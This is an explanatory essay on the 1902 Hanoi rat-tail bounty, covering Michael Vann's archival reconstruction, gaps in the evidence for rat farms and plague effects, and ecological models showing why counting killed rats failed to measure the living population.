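# The Hanoi Rat-Tail Bounty: A Case of Rewarding the Wrong Target

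## What happened in Hanoi in 1902

In 1902 the French colonial government of Hanoi offered residents one cent for every rat's tail they handed in, hoping to clear the city of rats before they spread bubonic plague. People cut tails from living rats, bred rats for their tails and brought in rats from elsewhere in northern Vietnam. Officials collected thousands of tails but saw no fall in the number of rats, and they gave up the scheme.

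The target of a scheme is the outcome it exists to bring about, which in Hanoi was fewer living rats and so less plague. A proxy is something measurable that people count or pay for in place of the target. Hanoi's proxy was rat tails, which clerks could count, unlike the living rats in the sewers. A bounty is a fixed payment for each animal, or for each body part offered as proof of a kill. Gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the target. In Hanoi, a hunter who cut off a rat's tail and let the rat go earned the same cent as one who killed it, but did not reduce the number of living rats.

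Michael Vann, a historian at California State University, Sacramento, reconstructed the episode. He came across a file of daily kill reports in the French colonial archives in 1995, and published an article on the hunt in 2003 and a graphic history, with the artist Liz Clarke, in 2018. He has also told the story in several interviews, which differ on some dates and figures but agree on the main events.

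### A new city and its sewers

France seized Hanoi in the 1880s and began to rebuild it almost at once. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Vann told Franceschini that the new rulers tore down pagodas and temples to make room for wide, straight avenues, government offices and villas for the colonists. By the end of 1895 much of the city was a building site. An article from the newspaper *L'Extrême-Orient*, reprinted in entreprises-coloniales.fr's *Hanoï Urbanisme, architecture, transformations* (2021), described gangs of labourers cutting new streets, tearing up old roadways and filling in ponds and ditches. On one street they had just closed the trenches for the new water supply. The city was about to lay out an avenue about 1,100 metres long and 25 metres wide along the citadel wall.

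Paul Doumer, who governed French Indochina (roughly today's Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia) from 1897 to 1902, took the rebuilding much further. He chose Hanoi as the colony's capital and wanted it to look like one. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, an article based on a talk by Vann, lists bridges, boulevards and an opera house among the results. Sewers attracted less notice, but the French were proud of them too. They justified the whole renovation as a fight against disease. Clean water and drains did help against cholera, which French troops from Algeria had brought to the city.

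The benefits went mostly to the French part of town. About 90 per cent of Hanoi's people, Vietnamese and Chinese, lived in the Old Quarter, a neighbourhood of 36 streets that covered a third of the city's area. The other 10 per cent had the remaining two-thirds, which consisted of the French Quarter and an administrative and military district to the west. On those figures, the Old Quarter was about eighteen times as crowded as the rest of the city. French villas had running water and flush toilets. In the Old Quarter, most people fetched water from public fountains, collectors carried off human waste in buckets before dawn, and the drains were little more than gutters.

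Because of this division, the rats caused alarm in the French Quarter, where the new sewers gave them shelter free of predators. Vann believes that these were brown rats that had stowed away on ships and trains from China and then spread through the tunnels. They climbed the outflow pipes of French houses, and residents reported rats coming out of their toilets.

### Plague, rats and fleas

By 1902 steamships were spreading bubonic plague around the world, so the rats were a danger. Ten years earlier they would have been little more than an embarrassment. The epidemic had begun in 1855 in the Chinese province of Yunnan, on Indochina's northern border. It killed more than 80,000 people in Canton (Guangzhou), reached Hong Kong in 1894, and went on to British India, Manila, Honolulu and San Francisco. In 1898 it broke out inside Indochina, at the coastal town of Nha Trang.

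Medical researchers had only just worked out what rats had to do with plague. Vann describes this in a review of a novel about Alexandre Yersin, a Swiss-born doctor who had trained at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. The French sent Yersin to Hong Kong in 1894. The British doctor in charge of the plague response there would not let him use the hospital laboratory, so Yersin worked in a hut of wood and thatch and bribed the morgue guards to let him take samples from the dead. He examined matter from their swollen lymph nodes, which give bubonic plague its name, under a microscope and found the bacterium that causes the disease. He had also seen rats coming out of the sewers to die in the streets. He was sure that they played some part in spreading plague, but he could not find out how, and for a time he suspected flies.

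Paul-Louis Simond, who took over from Yersin in Bombay in 1898, identified the rat flea as the carrier. A flea that has fed on an infected rat can pass the bacterium to another rat or to a human being. This discovery was about four years old when the Hanoi hunt began. It gave health officials a reason to hunt rats, one that their predecessors in earlier epidemics had lacked.

Yersin, one of the people who knew most about plague, had just arrived in Hanoi. Doumer had summoned him in 1902 to found a medical school. Yersin and his colleagues feared that plague would spread from southern China along the new steamship lines and the railway towards Yunnan. They now learned that rats, the animals most likely to carry it, were living under the best houses in the capital.

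Until then, the French had seen plague as a disease of other people. French health experts blamed the Chinese in particular for spreading it around Southeast Asia, according to Vann's comments in Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*. Rats in the villas, and then cases of plague among Europeans, made that belief hard to maintain. Vann attributes much of the urgency of the response to this shock. Residents of the crowded Old Quarter had lived with poor sanitation for years without any comparable effort to help them.

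### The hunt in the sewers

The campaign began in April 1902, a month after Doumer had left Indochina. The government hired Vietnamese workers to kill rats in the sewers and paid them for each rat. The hunters crawled through narrow, dark tunnels full of human waste, looking for animals that bit and might carry plague.

Each day someone recorded the number of rats killed in each of the city's two districts on a printed form. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), Vann described how the totals climbed from 500 on the first day to 700 on the second, then 1,000, and later 5,000 and 8,000. He had read some of the entries six years earlier on Freakonomics, an American radio programme about economics. The hunters reported 7,442 rats on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June, the highest figure in the file and about forty times the first day's. Totals between 7,000 and 14,000 were common.

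The forms showed an impressive amount of work but were no use for judging how many rats were still alive. The officials seem to have sensed this, because the supply of rats showed no sign of running out. Saigoneer gives an estimate of 35 to 70 young a year for a single pair of rats, and the hunters were not keeping up.

The hunt also caused trouble above ground. On 9 June the Resident-Superior of Tonkin, the senior French official in northern Vietnam, passed on complaints from French residents. They kept meeting rat-catchers who had climbed out of the manholes in their streets, filthy, stinking, and loaded with dead rats. The rat-catchers were bringing up in daylight the dirt that the sewers were supposed to carry out of the French Quarter unseen.

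The hunters also objected to doing dangerous work for very little money, and they went on strike for better pay. In Vann's account to Franceschini, the sewer workers' refusal to work comes first among the campaign's troubles, before any problem with tails. The government's method was not visibly reducing the number of rats, annoyed the residents it was meant to protect, and depended on a small workforce that was willing to strike.

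### One cent a tail

The government responded by extending the payment to anyone in the city who could show that they had killed a rat. On Freakonomics, Vann described this as an appeal to the civic responsibility of Hanoi's Vietnamese residents, with a cash reward attached. The bounty also required no foremen or wages, and a strike could not easily stop it. People could catch rats in houses, yards and markets as well as in the sewers, and the city would pay only for results.

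Most accounts put the bounty at one cent a rat. There were 100 cents in a piastre, the colony's currency, so a day's haul as large as the record of 12 June would have cost the city about 200 piastres. Yersin had set up his veterinary laboratory at Nha Trang in the 1890s with a government grant of some 5,000 piastres, enough to pay for half a million tails.

Officials then had to decide what they would accept as proof, and they asked for only the tail rather than the whole rat. Hunters would have had to carry whole rats to an office in the centre of town, and, as Vann explained to Gilbert, the people at city hall realised that they did not want thousands of dead rats there. This was a sensible objection in a city afraid of plague.

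Tails made the clerks' work much easier. They were small and easy to carry and count, and each rat had only one, so nobody could claim twice for the same animal. But a tail was weaker evidence than a carcass because it did not prove that the rat was dead. The whole scheme now relied on the assumption that anyone who cut off a rat's tail would also kill the rat.

For a while the results seemed to support the assumption. People turned in far more tails than anyone had expected, and the authorities congratulated themselves on finally finding a solution.

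### What the officials found

Doubts first arose because rats did not become scarcer as the tails piled up. The number of plague cases did not change noticeably either. Then people began to see live rats with no tails. Vann places these rats in the city in some accounts and just outside it in others, but he always explains that hunters were cutting off rats' tails and letting the animals go so that they could breed and supply more tails. Rats without tails could still breed, and their young were born with tails worth a cent apiece.

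A health official later found a rat farm while inspecting a village just beyond the city limits, in an area where, Vann told Freakonomics, smugglers and brothels did much of their business. The villagers were raising rats, cutting off their tails and taking the tails into Hanoi to collect the bounty. Further investigation turned up more farms in the suburban villages. While releasing a caught rat left the city no worse off than before, the farms produced rats that would not have existed without the bounty.

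Officials also discovered that dealers were bringing rats from all over Tonkin, the northern region of Vietnam, to supply the Hanoi market. Vann told Franceschini that the smugglers brought in other rodents as well, which suggests that the clerks were not examining the tails very closely. Vann has described the trade both as one in tails and as one in live animals. If the dealers sent only tails, Hanoi paid for rats killed or mutilated elsewhere and got nothing for its money. If they sent live animals, some of which presumably escaped, the city was paying to import the animals it was trying to get rid of.

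It took the authorities about three months to find all this out. In Vann's view, the black market in rats showed how little control the French had even over their own capital. They had designed Hanoi to look orderly and permanent and to display what their state could do, yet people on the edge of the city had been breeding rats at the government's expense for weeks without its knowledge. He pointed out to Gilbert that pirates on the Red River were threatening the city's security in the same years. Despite its formal power, the colonial state knew rather little about what its subjects were doing a short walk outside town, and it needed to know this to run a bounty that relied on their honesty.

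### After the bounty

The government withdrew the payment. According to Vann, the French were furious that they had been outwitted and had spent money on a scheme they now believed had increased the number of rats. The rat farms make that belief plausible, but Vann cites no count of living rats from before or after the bounty that could confirm it.

Plague remained a threat, and the authorities turned to controlling people as well as rats. They isolated the sick in lazarettes (quarantine hospitals), burned the belongings and often the homes of plague victims, and seized the bodies of the dead. Authorities elsewhere had already taken similar measures. In 1894 Yersin had watched British soldiers in Hong Kong burn the possessions of infected Chinese residents and wall off whole neighbourhoods, and a few years later fires set by the authorities in Honolulu had destroyed Chinatown. The hunt for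 rats in Hanoi also continued, in a grimmer form. Vann told Saigoneer that officials once dug a pit around a house, filled it with lye and set the building alight, and that burning rats came running out.

The French concluded that methods such as isolating patients and burning houses worked better than the bounty had. Vann gives no figures for plague cases under either policy, so it is hard to say how much better. There is reason to expect some difference, because officials carried out these measures themselves and could see that they had been done. Under the bounty, they paid for tails as evidence that someone else had killed a rat.

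The burden fell on the Vietnamese, who held demonstrations across the city. Vann learned of their grievances mainly from police reports, since few Vietnamese accounts survive. The seizure of bodies offended people more deeply than the loss of houses, because a family that could not bury its dead could not properly honour them as ancestors. The demonstrators had also noticed that the authorities did not burn down French houses when plague struck them.

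## What the records show and what they leave open

Most of the available information about the Hanoi rat hunt comes from Vann's research, which began with a single file. The file is good evidence that officials recorded hundreds of thousands of rats in a little over three months. The evidence for the rat farms is weaker, and no count of rats supports the popular belief that Hanoi ended up with more of them than before.

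### The file in Aix-en-Provence

Vann was a doctoral student in Aix-en-Provence when he found the file through an index card marked "destruction of animals in the city." He told Gilbert that the file contained 100 to 120 printed sheets, dating from about March or April 1902 to July. In a later interview with Franceschini, he described about a hundred identical forms, the earliest from April.

The dates make most sense if the hunt began in the last ten days of April. A hundred daily forms starting on 24 April would reach 1 August. The press reported a total of 7,985 rats for the last week of April, which is plausible given the low counts of the first few days. Hunters then brought in more than 4,000 rats a day in early May, 15,041 on 30 May, and a record 20,114 on 12 June.

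Vann remembered the counts then dropping from a few thousand rats one day to a few hundred the next, and then to a few dozen, until the last form recorded none. He found nothing in the file to explain the rise or the fall.

Vann doubts that anyone counted the rats carefully enough to support a figure as exact as 20,114. He told Franceschini that French officials in the colonies needed statistics to run a modern administration but did not have reliable ones. In his view, their figures for the city's population, plague cases and dead rats were all best guesses. The hunters' pay also depended on the count, so they had a reason to inflate it.

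It is not so strange that the forms came without an explanation. In *A Historiography of Great Animal Massacres*, Saha examines the 1920–21 annual report of the city government of Rangoon, in British Burma. The report described in some detail a plan to destroy crows' nests, which Hindu and Buddhist residents opposed, but barely mentioned the killing of 345,750 rats that same year. Saha argues that killing animals was routine for colonial officials, who thought it worth discussing only when it caused political trouble.

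### The documents behind the story

Vann spent about six years working out what the forms meant. He told Gilbert that he found memoirs, medical records and other official papers in Aix, Marseilles, Paris and Hanoi. Vann and Clarke reprint selected documents in their 2018 book, and its table of contents shows roughly which papers support which parts of the story.

The daily counts have the best support. The book reprints *Destruction des animaux, Hanoi-Ville*, a document by the Commissaire Central, the head of the city's police. It almost certainly comes from the file of forms. The complaints about filthy rat-catchers come from the Resident-Superior's letter of 9 June. The evidence for the strike is a report of July 1902, in which a Dr Serez told his superiors that the hunters had stopped work and were demanding higher pay. Police reports record the public anger over burned houses and seized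 bodies. On plague, the book includes a report by Dr Le Roy des Barres on deaths in Hanoi in 1903 and two accounts of the disease in Indochina as a whole.

None of the titles mentions rat farms, tailless rats or smugglers, but one of the documents may well describe them. One candidate is Claude Bourrin's memoir of life in Indochina between 1898 and 1908, which Vann and Clarke place just before the police document. Vann did not name his source for the farms when he talked to Freakonomics, Gilbert, Saigoneer or Franceschini. He also did not name the village or the official who found the first farm, or say how many farms there were.

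Reviewers liked the book but noticed a gap in its evidence. One pointed out that Vann works mainly from French archives and newspapers, so Vietnamese people appear only briefly, in snatches of conversation and a few translated poems. The same reviewer thought the book did little to develop its argument that the hunt shows colonised people resisting the state, and found some quotations without a precise reference. Another reviewer considered Vann very open about his methods. The book presents the story as a lecture by Vann to his students, and this reviewer thought the format reminded readers that they were getting one historian's interpretation.

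The comic pages need particular care as evidence. Vann said in *Confessions of a Rogue Historian* that he drew on memoirs and archives for historical figures such as Doumer. But he invented the conversation of two Frenchmen who stroll through the city and comment on events, so their remarks about rats or plague show only what Vann thought colonists might have said.

### Carcasses or tails

Vann's accounts differ on whether the large numbers on the forms refer to carcasses that hired workers brought out of the sewers or to tails that the public handed in.

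| Account | Who brought in the large numbers | Start of the public bounty | First sign of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freakonomics (2012) | Hired sewer teams | After the large totals | A rat farm, a few months later |
| Gilbert (2018) | Unclear | No date | Tailless rats, after about three months |
| Vann (2019) | The public, with tails | April | A tailless rat, in July |
| Saigoneer (2019) | Hired sewer teams | After the record of 12 June | Tailless rats, some weeks later |
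| Franceschini (2020) | The public, with tails | April | Rat farming, after three months |

If the forms record carcasses, the hired hunters killed rats in huge numbers, and the file contains no record of the tail bounty. If the forms record tails instead, some of the 20,114 rats listed for 12 June may still have been alive that evening.

Two dated documents support attributing the record to the hired workers. The Resident-Superior's letter shows that they were still going into the sewers around 9 June, three days before the record, and Dr Serez reported their strike in July. IFLScience's *The Great Rat Massacre of 1902 and How It Backfired Spectacularly* quotes Vann's description of a sewer worker "carrying hundreds of bloody rat corpses", so the workers were bringing up whole animals.

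The totals are hard to explain with sewer rats alone. Hanoi had about 19 kilometres of sewers in March 1902, so the record daily catch, on 12 June, was roughly one rat for every metre of sewer. Rangoon's total for a whole year averages fewer than 1,000 rats a day. Vann puts Hanoi's total for the whole period in the hundreds of thousands, and even 300,000 would be about 16 rats per metre. Rats breed fast and could move into the sewers from houses and yards, and the hired hunters may also have worked above ground, but the totals are still hard to believe for such a small sewer network.

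The same disagreement affects the date of the bounty. Vann wrote that the tail scheme seemed to work well from April into July, when an official saw a rat without a tail. That timing fits the three months the authorities took to discover the fraud, and the end of the bounty would explain why the counts on the forms fall to zero in July. But in this version the sewer workers refuse the job almost at once and the bounty replaces them, while the documents show them working in June and striking in July.

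In the versions told on Freakonomics and in Saigoneer, the government turns to the public only after the hired hunters reached their large totals, so mid-June at the earliest. The strike could then explain the zero in July. But three months of bounty payments would run into September or later, long after the tailless rat of July.

Both schemes may have run at once. The government paid the hired hunters by the rat from the start, and it may have opened the payment to everyone while they were still working. Vann told Franceschini that people took the tails to the police station, although in other interviews he mentioned city hall. The head of the police, whose office seems to have produced the forms, could have added tails and carcasses together. That would explain both the workers of 9 June and the size of the totals, but it is a guess. Vann has never described the forms as separating tails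 from carcasses.

The drop in catches in July looks more like hunters stopping work or officials stopping payment than hunters running out of rats. Vann remembered catches falling from thousands to dozens within days, which is very fast for a city's rats to die out. But catches also fall when a cull succeeds, so the forms alone cannot rule that explanation out.

### Figures that do not fit

Some accounts give the record as 20,112 rats on 21 June, a version Saigoneer took from Shay Maunz's article for Atlas Obscura. This figure and the one for 12 June probably refer to the same day, with a copying error in one of them, because the dates have the same digits in reverse order and the totals differ by only two rats. Vann read Freakonomics the 12 June figure from a spreadsheet, so his version is likely to be closer to the forms, although a spreadsheet is also a copy.

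According to Vietnamese accounts, a professor named Nguyễn Văn Tuấn found that the authorities had raised the payment to 4 cents a rat by 1904. This is odd if they had abandoned the bounty in 1902. They may have started paying for rats again when plague returned, perhaps only for whole rats or only to hired hunters. If so, the usual ending of the story, in which the French give up on paying for rats, is too simple. The document behind the figure would be worth finding because it might show what the officials changed.

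Nguyễn Văn Tuấn also gives a total of 55 million rats, which cannot be right for 1902. At 20,000 rats a day, close to the record, hunters would have needed about seven and a half years to kill that many. A hundred forms, each showing the record total, would add up to only about 2 million. At one cent each, 55 million rats would also have cost an equally implausible 550,000 piastres, 110 times the grant that paid for Yersin's laboratory at Nha Trang. A total of 550,000 rats would fit the forms fairly well, so someone may have added two zeros by mistake.

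### The rat farms

The farms are the best-known part of the story, and they probably existed. Vann has described them in much the same way since 2012. He also had no reason to look for a lesson in economics when he found the evidence. He told Franceschini that he first heard of perverse incentives, rewards that encourage behaviour that works against their purpose, when the producers of Freakonomics called him about his 2003 article. Officials also had no obvious reason to invent a rat farm, since reporting one meant admitting that their own scheme had paid for it.

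Online retellings add little evidence because they depend on Vann. The case for the rat farms therefore rests on his reading alone, and he has not identified the French documents in his interviews. No rat farmer's own account has turned up. The reports of tailless rats and smugglers have the same weakness.

The farms embarrassed the French more than the other frauds did, but if they existed, they probably supplied only a small share of the tails the city paid for. Saigoneer estimates that a pair of rats produces 35 to 70 young a year. At that rate, villagers would have needed about 5,000 to 10,000 breeding pairs to supply 1,000 tails a day, which was a tenth or less of a typical day's total in June. They would also have had only about three months to build up their stock. It was much quicker to catch wild rats or buy them from dealers elsewhere in Tonkin.

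### The number of living rats

The claim that Hanoi ended up with more rats is much weaker. Vann cites no count of living rats to support it, and none of the document titles in his book suggests one. The French came to believe it once they knew about the fraud. They had seen for themselves only that rats were not getting scarcer, which is evidence that the bounty failed but not that it made things worse.

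We can't settle the matter by reasoning about the likely effects either. The farms and the smuggling may have added rats, but the hired hunters killed a great many, and some of the people who handed in tails presumably killed their rats too. Ships and trains were also bringing in more. Vann does not describe Hanoi's rat farmers releasing their rats when the payments stopped, as the snake farmers do in the doubtful story of a cobra bounty in Delhi. The rat farms were outside the city, and Vann does not mention what became of the animals.

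### Plague after the bounty

According to Vietnamese accounts, Hanoi had 159 cases of plague and 110 deaths in 1903, the year after the bounty. Six of the patients were French, and two of them died. Officials recorded another 263 plague deaths between 1906 and 1908. The evidence connecting these deaths to the bounty is poor.

Plague may have reached Hanoi before the hunt. Vann wrote that people in both the French Quarter and the Asian neighbourhoods had already died of it when the city decided to kill the rats. But he told Gilbert that the hunt was meant to prevent an epidemic that officials feared would arrive from China. If plague was already in the city, the bounty did not bring it there, although it could still have helped it spread.

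Plague could also have reached Hanoi by other routes. The city held an international exhibition in 1902 and 1903, and goods for it arrived from many countries, along with any rats in the cargo. Hanoi's regular trade with southern China carried the same risk.

The bounty could have added to the danger, because dealers were moving rats around Tonkin during a pandemic and anyone who handled many rats risked bites from their fleas. If this had caused an outbreak, one would expect early cases among hunters, dealers or the villagers who kept rats, but Vann mentions none. The sources also disagree about whether disease declined during the hunt. One Vietnamese newspaper credited the hired hunters with an immediate fall in deaths from diseases that rats carry, whereas Saigoneer reported no noticeable change in plague cases after the public joined in.

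The true number of plague cases in 1903 was probably higher than the 159 recorded, because families hid sick relatives for fear of what the authorities would do. The French share of recorded cases, about 4 per cent, is also surprisingly low given Vann's remark to Saigoneer that plague hit the French neighbourhood hard. He may have meant another outbreak, or that it was hard on people who had thought themselves safe. Dr Le Roy des Barres's report on deaths in 1903 is the obvious place to check these numbers. To show that plague became worse after the bounty, a historian would also need comparable figures from before April 1902.

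## Why counting dead rats does not measure living rats

The tail count would have misled the officials even without the fraud that the Hanoi story is best known for. If every tail had come from a rat honestly killed inside the city, the officials would have known how many rats the hunters had killed, but not how many were left or whether the city was any safer from plague.

### From a tail to less plague

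The city paid for rat tails because it wanted less plague. For the bounty to work, each tail had to come from a dead rat, the killing had to reduce the number of living rats, and fewer living rats had to mean less plague.

A tail had to mean a dead rat, which the assumption of honest hunters guarantees.

The bounty could work only if killing rats left fewer alive than there would have been without the hunt. That is true just after a kill, but it stays true only if the survivors do not make up the loss by breeding more or living longer, and if no rats move in from elsewhere. Killing a pregnant female also reduces the population more than killing a rat that was about to starve, but a clerk would have paid one cent for either.

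For the bounty to work, having fewer living rats then had to reduce plague. The hunters had to kill rats that carried plague or were likely to catch it, in places where their fleas could reach people. Something also had to stop the fleas from spreading plague, because they leave a rat's body when it dies and look for another animal to bite.

### Stocks and flows

The number of living rats is a stock, an amount at one moment. The number of rats killed per day is a flow, an amount per unit of time. Kills are only one of the flows that change the stock:

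change in living rats per day = births + arrivals − natural deaths − departures − kills

Hanoi's clerks counted only the kills. If births and arrivals exceeded natural deaths and departures by 1,200 rats a day, hunters could hand in 1,000 tails a day and the city would still gain 200 rats a day.

Hunting also changes how many rats are born and how many die of other causes. *A Perspective on Rat Control* (Davis, 1952) explains that rats compete for limited food and shelter. Killing some rats leaves more for the rest, so fewer of the survivors die and breeding conditions improve, which partly offsets the killing.

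### The largest harvest that can last

Ecologists often use the logistic equation to describe a population with limited food and shelter. With hunting added, it is:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H

- N is the number of living rats and t is time in days, so dN/dt is the number of rats that the population gains or loses per day.
- r is the growth rate per rat per day, births minus natural deaths, when rats are few and food is plentiful.
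- K is the carrying capacity, the number of rats that the city's food and shelter can support.
- H is the harvest, the number of rats that hunters kill per day.

When rats are few, N/K is close to zero and the population grows by about rN rats a day before hunting. When N reaches K, 1 − N/K equals zero and growth stops. Growth is fastest in between, where the derivative of rN(1 − N/K) with respect to N, which is r − 2rN/K, equals zero. This happens at N = K/2, where the population grows by r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4, rats a day.

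If a rat population grows logistically, with a maximum daily growth rate of r per rat and a carrying capacity of K, hunters can kill at most rK/4 rats a day indefinitely. At a population of K/2, killing that many removes exactly the day's growth, so the number of living rats stays the same. If hunters keep killing more than that, the population eventually falls to zero.

Suppose the rats' maximum growth rate, r, is 0.01 per day and the carrying capacity, K, is 200,000. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for Hanoi. The largest sustainable harvest is then 0.01 × 200,000 / 4 = 500 rats a day. Hunters can deliver 500 tails a day indefinitely while 100,000 rats remain.

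If the city is full when the hunt starts, at 200,000 rats, hunters who deliver the same 500 tails a day reduce the population slowly. After 100 days, they have delivered 50,000 tails, but the city has only about 33,000 fewer rats. After a year, they have delivered 182,500 tails, nearly as many as there were rats at the start, and the city still has about 135,000 rats.

A steady count can also fit two very different populations. With these figures, a population of either 160,000 or 40,000 rats grows by 320 a day, so a harvest of 320 a day would hold either one level. The clerks would receive the same number of tails in both cases, even though a few extra kills would start the smaller population declining towards zero.

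The growth rate in the example is reasonable for brown rats. *Population Dynamics of Sewer Rats*, Barnett and Bathard's study of London sewers between 1947 and 1950, cites a breeding limit of 0.104 per rat per week, or about 0.015 per day. The equation is still a simplification, because it leaves out seasons and the rats' ages and assumes that no rats enter or leave the city. If rats arrived from outside, hunters could take more than rK/4 indefinitely.

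### What the Hanoi totals imply

At the height of the Hanoi hunt, daily totals were commonly 7,000 rats or more. Sustaining a harvest of 7,000 a day with r = 0.01 per day would have required a carrying capacity of about 2.8 million rats, with 1.4 million still alive. Even at the breeding limit of r = 0.015, the carrying capacity would have had to be about 1.9 million.

Those numbers look far too high. Barnett and Bathard estimated that the sewers of a heavily infested London district of about 50 acres held at least 400 rats when full. Their figure is a minimum and leaves out rats above ground, but at that density a day's catch of 7,000 would have emptied the sewers of seventeen such districts. If breeding could not have replaced the rats that the clerks recorded, three other explanations remain.

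The number of rats may have been falling, but officials did not notice rats becoming scarce. If Hanoi had 400,000 rats and could support no more, breeding would have added at most 1,000 a day, and a catch of 7,000 a day would have wiped them out in about two months. The bounty would then have been a great success, but the scarcity should have been visible well before the end.

Some rats may have arrived from outside the city, but thousands a day seems unlikely because rats mostly stay close to home. Awoniyi, Venegas-Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Population dynamics of synanthropic rodents after a chemical and infrastructural intervention*, note that rats may travel up to 90 metres to repopulate an area after a decline. Rats from the houses above could therefore have refilled the sewers and given the hunters more to catch for weeks, but this movement would not have increased the total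 number of rats in the city.

The counts may also have been dishonest. The hunters' pay depended on the count, so false figures are probably a large part of the explanation, perhaps along with a real fall in the number of rats that nobody could observe.

### High counts and falling counts

The size of a catch depends on how many rats there are and how hard people hunt them. Suppose each hunter catches one in every 20,000 of the city's rats per day. In a city of 100,000 rats, 100 hunters will bring in 500 a day. In a city of 50,000 rats, 200 hunters will also bring in 500. A high count can therefore mean that the hunters are getting rid of the rats, or that there are a lot of rats to catch.

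The Hanoi totals rose about fortyfold in roughly seven weeks. Even at its breeding limit, a rat population takes about 46 days to double, so nearly all of the rise must have come from more hunters, better hunting or a change in what the clerks counted.

In Baltimore, the number of rats trapped each year stayed almost the same while the number of living rats swung widely. According to *Trophic Garnishes*, researchers removed 276 rats from 20 alley systems in one year and 267 in the next. The trapping reduced the estimated population of an alley by an average of 56 per cent in the first year and 52 per cent in the second, and the rats had evidently made up much of the loss in between.

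A falling count is just as hard to interpret. The rat laboratory in Paris examined 14,765 rats in 1921 but only about 2,000 a year between 1922 and 1930. *Of rats and children*, a history of early research on plague and malaria, attributes the drop to a new city policy of setting traps only two or three times a year, in places with a known problem. Anyone using the laboratory's totals to estimate the rat population of Paris would have concluded that most of the rats had disappeared in 1922.

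Catches can even rise and fall while trappers work at a constant rate. *Induced mass movements of small mammals* (1962) describes this pattern in small mammals that live in groups of about a dozen. The daily catch falls for about ten days, rises for five to eight days, and then falls again, so that by day 30 there is almost nothing left to catch. An official who looked only at the first ten days would think the job was nearly done, and a week later might think the animals were multiplying.

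### How quickly rats come back

Field studies in cities and villages have tested whether killing rats reduces the number of living rats. It usually does at first, but the effect rarely lasts more than a few months.

Barnett and Bathard followed the rats in two London sewer districts after the borough had poisoned them. They measured the result by putting out weighed wheat at the manholes, usually every six weeks, and recording how much the rats ate, rather than by counting dead rats. Two standard treatments in one district killed 88 and 85 per cent of the rats, but each time the population was back near its maximum within six months. A double treatment in the other district left only about 3 per cent alive, and the number of rats then grew faster than after any other treatment.

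Barnett and Bathard concluded that rats had moved in from the surface during that last recovery, because the population grew faster than breeding alone would allow. They thought breeding could explain the other recoveries. But to grow tenfold in 26 weeks, a population has to increase by an average of about 0.089 per rat per week, and by more than that at the start if growth slows later. The highest rate they reported for these recoveries was only 0.073, so newcomers may have contributed to every one. The illustrative model also underestimates how quickly rats recover from hunting, since with r = 0.01 a population would need more than 14 months to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its maximum.

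Researchers in Baltimore saw the same pattern in the 1940s, when they poisoned between 50 and 90 per cent of the rats on a city block and the population recovered within months, according to History News Network. Davis compared three blocks there after a skilled technician had used warfarin, a poison that stops blood from clotting. The number of rats fell by 96 per cent in the block with the fewest rats, 85 per cent in another, and 69 per cent in the block with the most, where it quickly returned to its original level.

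In Madagascar, where plague is still common, rats returned within a month. *Rodent control to fight plague* (Rahelinirina, Scobie and colleagues, 2021) compared live traps, snap traps and poison in 12 villages, with three villages for each method and three left untreated. The researchers treated the houses for five nights every four weeks from May to September 2019. Footprints on tiles coated with chalk powder showed less rodent activity just after each treatment. A month after the last treatment, they trapped in all 12 villages and found no difference between treated and untreated houses. Few of the females in treated houses were pregnant, so the new rats had probably come in from the fields, though the numbers were too small to be sure.

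More persistent killing keeps rodent numbers down for longer. *Rodent control to fight Lassa fever* reports that villagers in Guinea saw few rodents for two to three months after 30 days of poisoning. On an island, where replacements cannot walk in, killing can eliminate rats permanently. New Zealand's Campbell Island had an exceptionally dense rat population until 2001, when a baiting campaign removed it in four weeks, according to *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand*. In Hanoi, replacements could come from the railways, river port and farmland nearby.

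The most lasting urban results came from lowering the number of rats that a place can support. *Political animals* (Prabhu, 2022) quotes Hussein Khalil, a disease ecologist who works in Salvador, Brazil, and who argues that a place able to support 100 rats will soon have 100 again, even if people kill them all. Davis reported that landlords and tenants on one Baltimore block repaired floors, cemented cellars and cleaned yards on the health department's orders, and that the rats eventually disappeared. In Salvador, Awoniyi and colleagues checked 117 sites in a poor neighbourhood between 2014 and 2017, using plates that record rats' tracks. The city paved streets and altered open sewers in all three valleys of the neighbourhood and put down poison in two. The share of sites with tracks fell from 70 to 28 per cent, and numbers began to recover only after about ten months. The size of the effect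 is uncertain because the study had no valley without works for comparison.

Hanoi's bounty paid for tails, so it did not reward better drains or cleaner yards. A resident who sealed a rat's way into the house would have earned nothing, even if that did more good than killing a dozen rats.

### Dead rats and disease

A lasting fall in the number of rats would probably have reduced plague somewhat, but much less reliably than the officials assumed. In Madagascar, rats are most numerous in June and July, when few people have plague. Fleas peak around November, and human cases follow in December and January.

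Rasoamalala, Ramasindrazana and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the role of rat and flea population dynamics on the seasonality*, built a mathematical model of these cycles from surveys of rats and fleas and records of human cases, then used it to compare ways of controlling plague. Killing only rats prevented some human cases, killing only fleas prevented more, and killing both together worked best. Halving both populations in September, early in the plague season, prevented an estimated 53 per cent of the year's cases. The same reduction in March prevented about 5 per cent, and the margin of error included a rise in cases. A count of dead rats would not have distinguished these two campaigns.

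Killing rats could also make an outbreak worse by driving infected fleas to bite people, as Matthew Keeling and Chris Gilligan concluded from a model in 2000. Keeling told Travis, in *Model explains bubonic plague's persistence*, that killing rats after people had fallen ill would just release many infected fleas, and recommended insecticide instead. Rasoamalala and colleagues tested this by fitting one version of their model in which fleas turn to people when rats are scarce and another without this effect. The version without the effect fitted the Malagasy data slightly better. The danger is plausible, especially in the middle of an outbreak, but their data show no sign that it was important.

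The tail bounty did nothing to reduce that risk, because an honest hunter could cut off the tail and leave the carcass, with its fleas, wherever the rat had died.

Culling can also change how many of the surviving rats carry a disease. In *Effects of Culling on Leptospira interrogans Carriage by Rats*, Lee, Byers and colleagues (2018) trapped rats at 12 sites in Vancouver and, at five of those sites, killed the rats they caught on the central blocks. They tested 430 rats for the bacterium that causes leptospirosis, a disease that can damage the kidneys and lungs. On the blocks with killing, the odds that a rat carried the bacterium were 9.55 times as high after the cull as before. The researchers suggest that the survivors fought over rank and infected one another. They caught only 39 rats on those blocks after the cull, so the estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be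 anywhere from 1.75 to 78. They also could not measure how many rats remained, so the total risk to people may still have fallen.

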